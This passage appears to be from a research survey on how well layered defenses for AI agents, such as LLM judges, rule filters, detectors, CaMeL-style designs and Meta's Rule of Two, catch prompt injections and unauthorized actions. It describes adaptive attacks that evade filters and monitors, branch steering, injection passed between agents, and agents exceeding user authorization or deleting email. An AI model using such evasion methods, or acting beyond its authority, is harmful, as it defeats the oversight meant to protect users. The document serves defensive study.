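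Whether escalations count as misses or catches also affects which stack looks best. If they count as misses, all four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules combined with any one judge missed between 7 and 14. If they count as catches, the four judges together missed 5, fewer than the rules combined with any single Claude model.

The right count depends on how the human responds, which Yang did not test. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, people would stop about 6 of the 47 actions GPT-5.5 escalated, and the model's miss rate would be 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure. Reviewers might do better if they received only the few actions a judge considered doubtful. If no reviewer is available, the outcome depends on whether the software blocks the action or lets it through after a delay.

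### Unfamiliar actions and uncertain independence

The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two collections, but 52.9% of those in the cloud collection. At that miss rate, even rules whose misses were fully independent of a judge's would stop only about half of the attacks that got past the judge. In the second collection, the rules with a judge did better than two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons, with escalations counted as misses. In the cloud collection, they did better in only one. Rules therefore make a good second layer only against the kinds of action the rule writers anticipated.

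The contrast was also weaker on data from outside the project. Yang ran the rules and three Claude models as judges on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60–73%. On a scale where 0 means the most overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the project's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but they were far from independent of them.

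The difference may arise because the project adjusted its rules to fit its own labels. If the team labeled a debatable action as dangerous, several judges might reasonably allow it while a rule written for that case blocked it. The judges' misses would then look correlated with each other but not with the rules' misses. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rules had no such advantage in the cloud collection, and the median correlation there was still only 0.10 between the rules and a judge, compared with 0.53 between judges.

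Even on the project's own data, Yang does not claim to have established independence. With only seven joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the rules and Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang tested whether a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by a judge by less than a factor of two, and none of the four rules-judge pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as evidence of independence because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses are clearly correlated, also passed.

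The individual miss rates were unstable too. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms. In a later run under somewhat different conditions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. The difference between the pairs was more stable. The later run used fixed versions of the Claude models. With escalations counted as misses, the rules paired with a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges scored 1.20 to 1.37.

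We also can't tell how much of the overlap between judges comes from some actions being hard for every judge, because the estimate depends on which checks are used to measure difficulty. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it, as Alotaibi and Ahmed do. Difficulty accounts for 54% of the excess joint misses when the score uses only the other two judges. The share falls to 32% when the score also includes the rules, because the rules' misses are a weak indicator of what is hard for a judge. If escalations count as misses, the shares are 62% with only the judges and 48% with the rules included.

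The comparisons of judges from different vendors have the same problem. When Hossain and colleagues used small open models to determine which cases were hard, difficulty explained none of the correlation between frontier judges on their main benchmark. When they used other frontier judges instead, accounting for difficulty reduced the correlation from about 0.47 to 0.28. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voting. Cases that are hard for frontier models don't always seem to be hard for people or weaker models, so the estimate depends heavily on whose mistakes define difficulty.

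Yang tested whether judges share a tendency to overlook disguised commands. Encoded or indirect commands got past two judges together less often than other dangerous actions did, but the test relied on very few cases in which both judges missed the action.

The people and models that wrote the dangerous actions in these tests did not tailor them to get past a particular combination of rules and judges. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and include text in it to mislead the judge.

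## Measured overlap between filters under attack

Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense, often succeed where fixed attacks fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

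*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers usually use "adaptive" to describe an attacker who knows how the defense works, while security specialists use it for one who keeps adjusting the attack after each attempt. The strictest tests use an attacker who does both.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defenses for web-browsing agents one at a time, using deceptive pop-ups on copies of ordinary websites. With no defense, attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, cut this to 15.9%. When an automated attacker could revise each page over as many as ten attempts, the rate against SnapGuard rose to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's original alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in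 the screenshots had set off, so the test with fixed attacks had mostly measured an incidental feature of page design.

Retraining a different detector on the fixed pages cut their success rate from 87% to zero, but the detector then raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. The agent used a small model that was easy to fool, so these rates may not apply to stronger agents. The experiment can't show whether two defenses would have missed the same pages.

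### Seven safeguards around a chat model

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a whole stack of seven safeguards against adaptive attackers. The safeguards protect chat models from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model produce harmful text. None of them guards an agent's memory or tool calls, and the two models they protect, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, date from 2023. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that the stack includes only one LLM judge and no handwritten rules. The figures therefore don't apply to agents, but the method does, because anyone measuring an agent's layers under attack will face the same problems.

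The table gives results for Vicuna, the more weakly protected model. Both attacks are automated searches that tailor each prompt to the safeguard. The first two columns of figures show how often 300 attempts produced a harmful answer, and the last shows how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main attack | Second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
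| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the chat model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Flags unusual text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the chat model's activity at an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads its activity at a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusals | 75% | 7% | 39% |
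| Altered copies | Runs several altered copies of the request and takes a vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Most safeguards had almost no effect on the main attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older, fixed attack and none from the adaptive search.

A language model graded the answers and made some errors. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers by hand, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful, while the automated graders judged 402 harmful. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. Errors of this size couldn't explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but they could affect the smaller differences.

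### Three questions about overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How much gets through when the attacker faces the assembled stack?

Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same request without being fooled by the same prompt. Suppose an attacker finds one wording of a request that gets past a filter and another that gets past a guard model. If each safeguard would have caught the wording that fooled the other, using them together would stop both prompts.

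### The same requests, with and without safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main attack three times against each safeguard, using the same 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests succeeded. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

The high correlations between safeguards aren't clear evidence of a shared weakness, because three runs of the attack with no safeguard also correlated with one another, at 0.62 on average. Some requests are easier than others to get answered, so repeated attacks tend to succeed on the same ones. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three correlations between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so the experiment can't distinguish any pair's overlap from the overlap between repeated attacks with no safeguard.

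The safeguards are still not independent, since their correlation is near 0.6. But differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, account for 71% of the average correlation by one method and 83% by another.

The control is also limited, because two safeguards that do nothing both leave the attacker facing the bare model and will therefore correlate at about 0.62, whatever their designs have in common. Most of these safeguards were close to useless against this attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether effective safeguards share flaws. The guard model was effective, but it failed on so few requests that its correlations with the others, between 0.01 and 0.11, carry little information.

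Llama-2 posed a similar problem because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without a safeguard. The three control estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range for a useful comparison. The results seemed to confirm those from Vicuna after two runs, but not after the third.

### Safeguards that changed almost nothing

To answer the question about shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 finished attack prompts, 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model. They then tested all 800 on every safeguard and on the unprotected model.

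Four of the seven safeguards passed along the model's own answer to at least 770 of the prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so they failed on the same prompts and had a correlation of 1. Without the unprotected model for comparison, an analyst could easily mistake this inactivity for a serious shared flaw.

These four safeguards all depend on a threshold, which the researchers set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. With stricter thresholds, the safeguards might have caught more attacks but also blocked more ordinary instructions. The shared-prompt results come from a single run.

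A safeguard can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the probe blocked 64% of attacks, even though it barely reduced the number of harmful answers.

### What gets through the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the main attack against stacks of filters. For comparison, they predicted each stack's result from the separate tests of each filter, counting a request as getting through only if it had gotten past every filter in the stack.

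| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 47.3%. It still did better than its best member, which let through 64.7% alone. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. On Llama-2, even the six-layer stack did no better than its best member. The stack let through 6.3% of requests, compared with 5.3% for that member alone and a predicted 1.3% for the stack.

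Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the members. Much of it may have a simpler cause. The search is partly random, so it can fail on a request in one run and succeed in the next. Using the control correlation of 0.62, two runs with no safeguard would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests, although each run succeeds on 74%. That is a gap of seven points with no safeguards to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs were only seven to nine points. The six-layer prediction requires six separate searches to succeed on the same request, so bad luck in any one of them makes the stack look stronger. Whatever the cause, a developer who combined separate test results this way would expect too much of the stack.

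The prediction for false refusals was also too optimistic. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, but the seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that had passed every safeguard separately. The refusal prompt and the vote over altered copies both change what the model generates, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, and ordinary requests would probably be refused less often.

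The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the false refusals and lowered attack success by less than a percentage point, a drop that could be chance. Llama-2 refused half of its harmless requests even with no safeguard. All seven safeguards together blocked all 300 attacks on it, but also all 100 harmless requests.

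### A different attack changes the ranking

The guard model looks like the only safeguard worth keeping against the main attack, but it seems to have done little against the second search. That search made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request, yet it got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 22% when there was no safeguard. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker searched for different prompts in each case.

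The refusal prompt, by contrast, was useless against the main attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who had tested only the main attack would probably have dropped the prompt.

Together, the guard model and the refusal prompt might resist both attacks, but this pair wasn't among the four tested. The refusal prompt alone also refused 39% of harmless requests. A real attacker could try both searches, and in the experiment at least one of them got past the guard model in 64 of 300 attempts (21%).

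### What a filter leaves for the next layer

A filter would make the next layer's job easier if it missed mostly weak attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) examined this with three prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas ran each detector on 210 documents with hidden instructions, recorded which ones it missed, then gave all 210 to two small language models with no other defense.

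For the ProtectAI detector and the larger Meta detector, 38–44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37–46% of the attacks they caught. The smaller Meta detector caught too few attacks for a useful comparison. The next layer would face fewer attacks, but these results don't suggest that they would be weaker.

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed only about a 0.1–0.7% probability of being attacks. This is a problem for designs that send only borderline cases to a more careful check, as SafeHarness does with tool calls, because these attacks wouldn't look borderline.

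Biswas used an automated rewriter to help attacks evade the detectors. On a sample of 91 attacks, rewriting raised the larger Meta detector's miss rate from 59% to 99% but lowered the share that worked on the target model from 38.5% to 15.4%. Rewriting an attack to evade a filter can therefore make it less effective, though an attacker who optimized for both evasion and success might lose less.

The three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of 150 attacks that changed how the model should respond without adding harmful content, so at least 53 of the attacks must have gotten past all three. Biswas calls this a shared blind spot. The miss rates alone don't show that the detectors' failures are correlated, because three independent detectors with these rates would still all miss about 46% of the attacks. An LLM judge missed about 80% of attacks of the same kind, so adding one might not help much.

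The same three detectors missed only 1–14% of jailbreak prompts, which is another reason not to apply results from chat models to agents that read documents. The surrounding document seems to be part of the reason detectors miss injected instructions. ProtectAI's detector gave harmless-looking injected instructions an average attack score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. Neutral padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so length wasn't the cause. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found a similar effect in legal contracts, where detectors flagged some instructions as little as 2% of the time, although they recognized the same instructions in isolation.

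Some detectors make different enough errors that combining them helps. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which detectors will be reliable for each input and calls an LLM judge when their combined verdict is uncertain. On 255 fixed attacks, the system missed 6.3%, while the judge alone missed 11.8%. The system also accepted fewer harmless inputs, 92.8% compared with 97.9%. An adaptive attacker might learn which inputs the system sends to a weak detector, so its advantage in catching attacks could shrink.

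### Repetition in attack data

Developers often use automated tools to find working attacks, then retrain an agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defense. They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

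They then retrained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B and with a second training method. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
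| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct responses | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of correct responses | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four cases, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The Llama-8B collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so comparing them says little about the effect of size. The main evidence that a larger collection gives a weaker defense is the difference between 11 and 19 tasks, which is suggestive but could be chance. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable.

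He et al. suspect that both tools kept finding the same few tricks in new words. They sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well each collection, as it grew, covered the techniques in an unfamiliar set. Coverage stopped improving early for both tools. Their own tool, which is rewarded for finding new techniques, reached much higher coverage and produced the strongest defense in all four cases. It also collected the most attacks, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of size.

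Repetition in the test attacks can also distort measurements of overlap. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test attacks are rewordings of one trick, and two layers both recognize that trick but miss everything else. Their measured joint miss rate would be 10%, yet an attacker who switched to any other trick in the set would always get through. Sorting the attacks by type, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend, would reveal the problem. Two layers trained on the same repetitive collection might also have the same gaps, but He and colleagues retrained single agents and didn't test that.

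## What developers report about their own layered defenses

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack, including records of what their agents do on real work, but they choose what to publish. Google and Microsoft describe their layers of defense in some detail without giving miss rates. Anthropic and OpenAI give figures for their programming agents, mostly from tests they designed or paid for.

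### Where four companies put their layers

Microsoft (2025) contrasts deterministic defenses with probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it fails. All four companies combine the two. The Chrome row in the table draws on *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), and the Codex row draws on *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

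| Product | Input | Decision | Execution and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode (Anthropic) | Model: a probe scans tool results and adds warnings | Model: a judge reviews actions that fixed rules haven't already allowed | Rule: approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex with Auto-review (OpenAI) | No separate layer described | Model: a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox | Rule: the sandbox limits access to files and the network |
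| Chrome's agent (Google) | Model: a classifier checks each page | Model: a "critic" vets each action | Rule: the browser confines the agent to approved sites and asks the user before opening sensitive ones |
| Copilot and related products (Microsoft) | Model: labels on outside text, and a trained classifier | No separate layer described | Rule: access controls, and blocks on known ways to leak data |

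The developers' defenses rely mainly on models at the input and decision stages and mainly on rules at execution, much as Zhang and colleagues recommended for AgentWard. None of the developers describes checking what an agent saves to persistent memory.

A deterministic check is only as good as its rule. Microsoft had been blocking known ways to leak data for at least a year when SearchLeak got data out of Copilot through Bing. In Chrome, a fixed mechanism enforces the list of approved sites, but a variant of the critic decides which sites belong on it. Parker wanted separate lists for sites the agent may read and sites where it may also act, but Google first released a simpler version with only the second. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a newer account from Google, describes the same main layers and still gives no miss rates.

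OpenAI uses other defenses for ChatGPT besides filtering the text that reaches it. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI explains that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Most known attempts to make ChatGPT send out private information fail because its safety training leads it to refuse, and OpenAI also limits what the agent can do if an attack misleads it. A check called Safe Url examines whether the links an agent is about to open contain information from the conversation. If they do, it either asks the user or blocks the request. OpenAI says this protects only against quiet leaks through the URL and doesn't make the page trustworthy.

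OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found in its own testing. An automated attacker, trained to mislead the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's CEO a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this one and advises users to read confirmation requests carefully.

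### Published miss rates and false alarms

Anthropic's judge for Claude Code works in two steps. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first flagged. When Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The second step also made the judge less safe, because the judge blocks an action only if both steps flag it, so a miss by either one lets the action through. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the second step raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-step rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had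 agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history.

The table compares these results with Anthropic's other tests and OpenAI's.

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions beyond the user's authorization | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
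| Anthropic: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the judge | 7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic actions beyond the user's authorization | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 0.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% |

OpenAI's headline figure for prompt injection is 0.7%, which covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. A footnote gives a figure of 9.8%, which also includes deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

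OpenAI reports that its reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Counting these refusals as false alarms assumes that the users were right to approve the requests, but Anthropic's data suggest that people approve almost everything.

Neither company's figures cover harmful actions that never reach the judge. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never examine its actions.

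Claude Code has a similar gap, because edits to files inside the user's project skip the judge. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for system maintenance, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that skipped the judge, so a better judge wouldn't have caught them. The miss rate is probably much lower in ordinary use, where requests are usually clearer.

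Anthropic also paid a company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. The attacks were also tailored to an older Claude model, not to auto mode.

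The same test is more informative about OpenAI's layer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and the test left out both companies' browser safeguards.

### Giving each layer different information

Anthropic based its decision to hide the agent's explanations and tool results from the judge partly on experiment. When the judge received them, it did worse on actions that exceeded the user's authorization. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic settled on giving the judge the tool calls and the user's messages.

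Anthropic later gave the judge more context from the machine, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested the judge on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Google's critic for Chrome receives only metadata about a proposed action, so a hostile page can't pass text to it directly. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer that only has to decide whether an action should run, because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer replaces the human approver and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

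These choices remove some shared causes of failure but not others. Google built both the critic and the agent's planner with Gemini, and OpenAI's reviewer is a second Codex agent. The critic or reviewer may therefore make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, even when the two read different text. Chrome also uses versions of its critic to approve both actions and new sites, so one weakness could affect both layers.

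Anthropic argues that its probe and judge "compound". An injected instruction has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the judge accepts. The judge doesn't receive the instruction, so an attacker can't use the same words to get past both layers, which is a good reason to expect less overlap in their failures. But an attacker could aim for an action that looks authorized, and the probe doesn't help when the agent exceeds its authority without any hostile text. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same attack gets past both.

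### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, doesn't try to recognize attacks. Google DeepMind developed it in 2025 to limit what outside text can do even if the agent reads an attack. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that handles untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on it, describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

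1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, with tags recording where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never reads it.
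5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

If the office assistant used CaMeL to write to Friday's visitor, the privileged model would plan to search the mailbox, extract the directions and email them to the visitor. A hostile message in the mailbox could change the directions, but it couldn't add a recipient or a search, because CaMeL keeps outside text from becoming part of the plan. The assistant would still have sent the outdated advice about the side door, because CaMeL's tags record the source of a fact but not whether it is true.

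The policies in the last step matter a great deal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL with policies turned off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks exploited a user request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would run whatever tool the file named, so the file's author effectively controlled the plan.

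Any design of this type has difficulty when the user asks the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four separately developed designs left the same few cases unsolved, and interprets these cases as a limit of the whole approach. In reliability theory, these are shared hard cases, so layering two of the designs would add little protection against them.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is genuine. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists this assumption among CaMeL's limitations and proposes screening the request first. A forged click in Claude for Chrome, or a link that fills in a request for Copilot, would reach CaMeL's privileged model as a trusted instruction.

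### What later designs fix, and what they cost

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system in which a main agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The main agent treated the summary as untrusted data but included it in its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and so planned an extra email to an outsider.

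Each agent had followed its own rules, and the failure happened at the handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a hierarchy of agents loses the guarantee if it includes an untrusted tool and its agents can freely put tool results into the instructions they send each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

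Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL alone, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defense. Multi-CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence for it than these results, because it rules out this kind of failure whatever the attacker writes. But the tests used no security policies, so hostile data could still change the content of a planned message.

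In a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one additional point for the two strongest. Stronger models seem to lose less because they plan better without seeing the data.

*CapLite* (2026) compares its design with CaMeL and three others on small language models. The undefended agent used about 28,000 tokens per task, and the number of tokens processed largely determines the cost of running a model.

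| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About the same as CapLite | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

CaMeL failed against 20 of 13,935 attacks. The three designs that completed more tasks also let through more attacks. CapLite provides strong protection without using many tokens, but it still makes the agent less useful.

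Planning in advance is harder for an agent that works through a screen, because it can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for what might happen, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in CaMeL's usual test tasks. At best, large commercial models kept 57% of their normal performance.

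An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice and the agent clicks it, as the plan allows. A policy on clicks is hard to write because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers instead tried two redundant checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model. They then designed an attack on each check. Fake notices in the page's code undermined the first, and tiny changes to an image's pixels could make the first model's answer look right to the second model.

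Microsoft has added a related design, FIDES, to its software kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that each piece of content carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. For instance, once an agent has read a private file, a rule can stop it from posting a public comment, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and processes it with a quarantined model.

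FIDES is still experimental, and Microsoft acknowledges its weaknesses. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. Unless the developer removes it, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted, which could block a lot of legitimate work. Developers can have FIDES ask a person to approve a blocked action, but that brings back the problem of people approving too readily.

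### Meta's Rule of Two

The "Rule of Two", which Meta proposed in October 2025, is a simpler way to limit the damage from prompt injection. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties, of which an agent should have no more than two in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

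According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an email assistant that, like the office assistant, has all three properties: it reads mail from strangers, has access to the user's inbox and sends replies. To apply the rule, a designer would first decide which property the task can do without. The assistant could read mail only from known senders, work without access to the private inbox, or write drafts for the user to send. Each option prevents a stranger's email from causing a leak of private data but makes the assistant less useful. Copilot also had all three properties when EchoLeak succeeded, because it could communicate externally just by displaying an image.

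The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on detecting anything. However, it counts properties within a single session, and persistent memory carries information from one session to the next. On Monday, an agent without access to private data could read a hostile web page and save a note about it. On Tuesday, it could load the note, read the user's files and send email. Neither session breaks the rule unless the designer counts the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input.

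The Rule of Two diagram that Conffab reproduces labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is too strong. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email had access to her inbox and the ability to change it, which was enough to do harm without any hostile input. The rule is meant to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection, and it offers little protection against an agent's own mistakes.

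### Who is responsible for each layer

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for companies that develop advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for agent security among five parties. Model developers work on resistance to prompt injection and memory poisoning, and on safeguards for tools. Deployers, who offer agents to users, handle sandboxes, permissions, monitoring and logs. Users decide how much access to grant. Outside parties that agents deal with, such as merchants, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. The brief defines tool and harness providers as a fifth group but assigns them no specific duties. (A harness is the software that manages a model's tools and memory.)

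The Forum recommends tailoring each party's guidance to the layers it controls. This is practical, but many cross-stage failures happen between one party's layers and another's. In AIR's experiment with the design skill, the marketplace and the users could each reasonably claim to have done their part, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the linked page had changed.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, organizes its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by risk. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes two of these risks. One is that an agent trusts unverified input too readily or bypasses human confirmation, and the other is that the agent's own configuration is malicious or compromised. The paper proposes auditing the first risk by tracing suspicious content back to its source and forward to the action it influenced, which would follow a failure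 across several stages. A list of risks helps with coverage, but a company could address all ten with layers that miss the same attacks.

Guidance on combining layers doesn't set a standard for how independent the layers should be either. Microsoft advises organizations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine probabilistic with deterministic defenses. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends continuous testing and filters before, during and after execution. The Forum calls for better benchmarks and more adversarial testing. Neither AWS nor the Forum asks anyone to show that layers fail independently or to measure how often they fail together.

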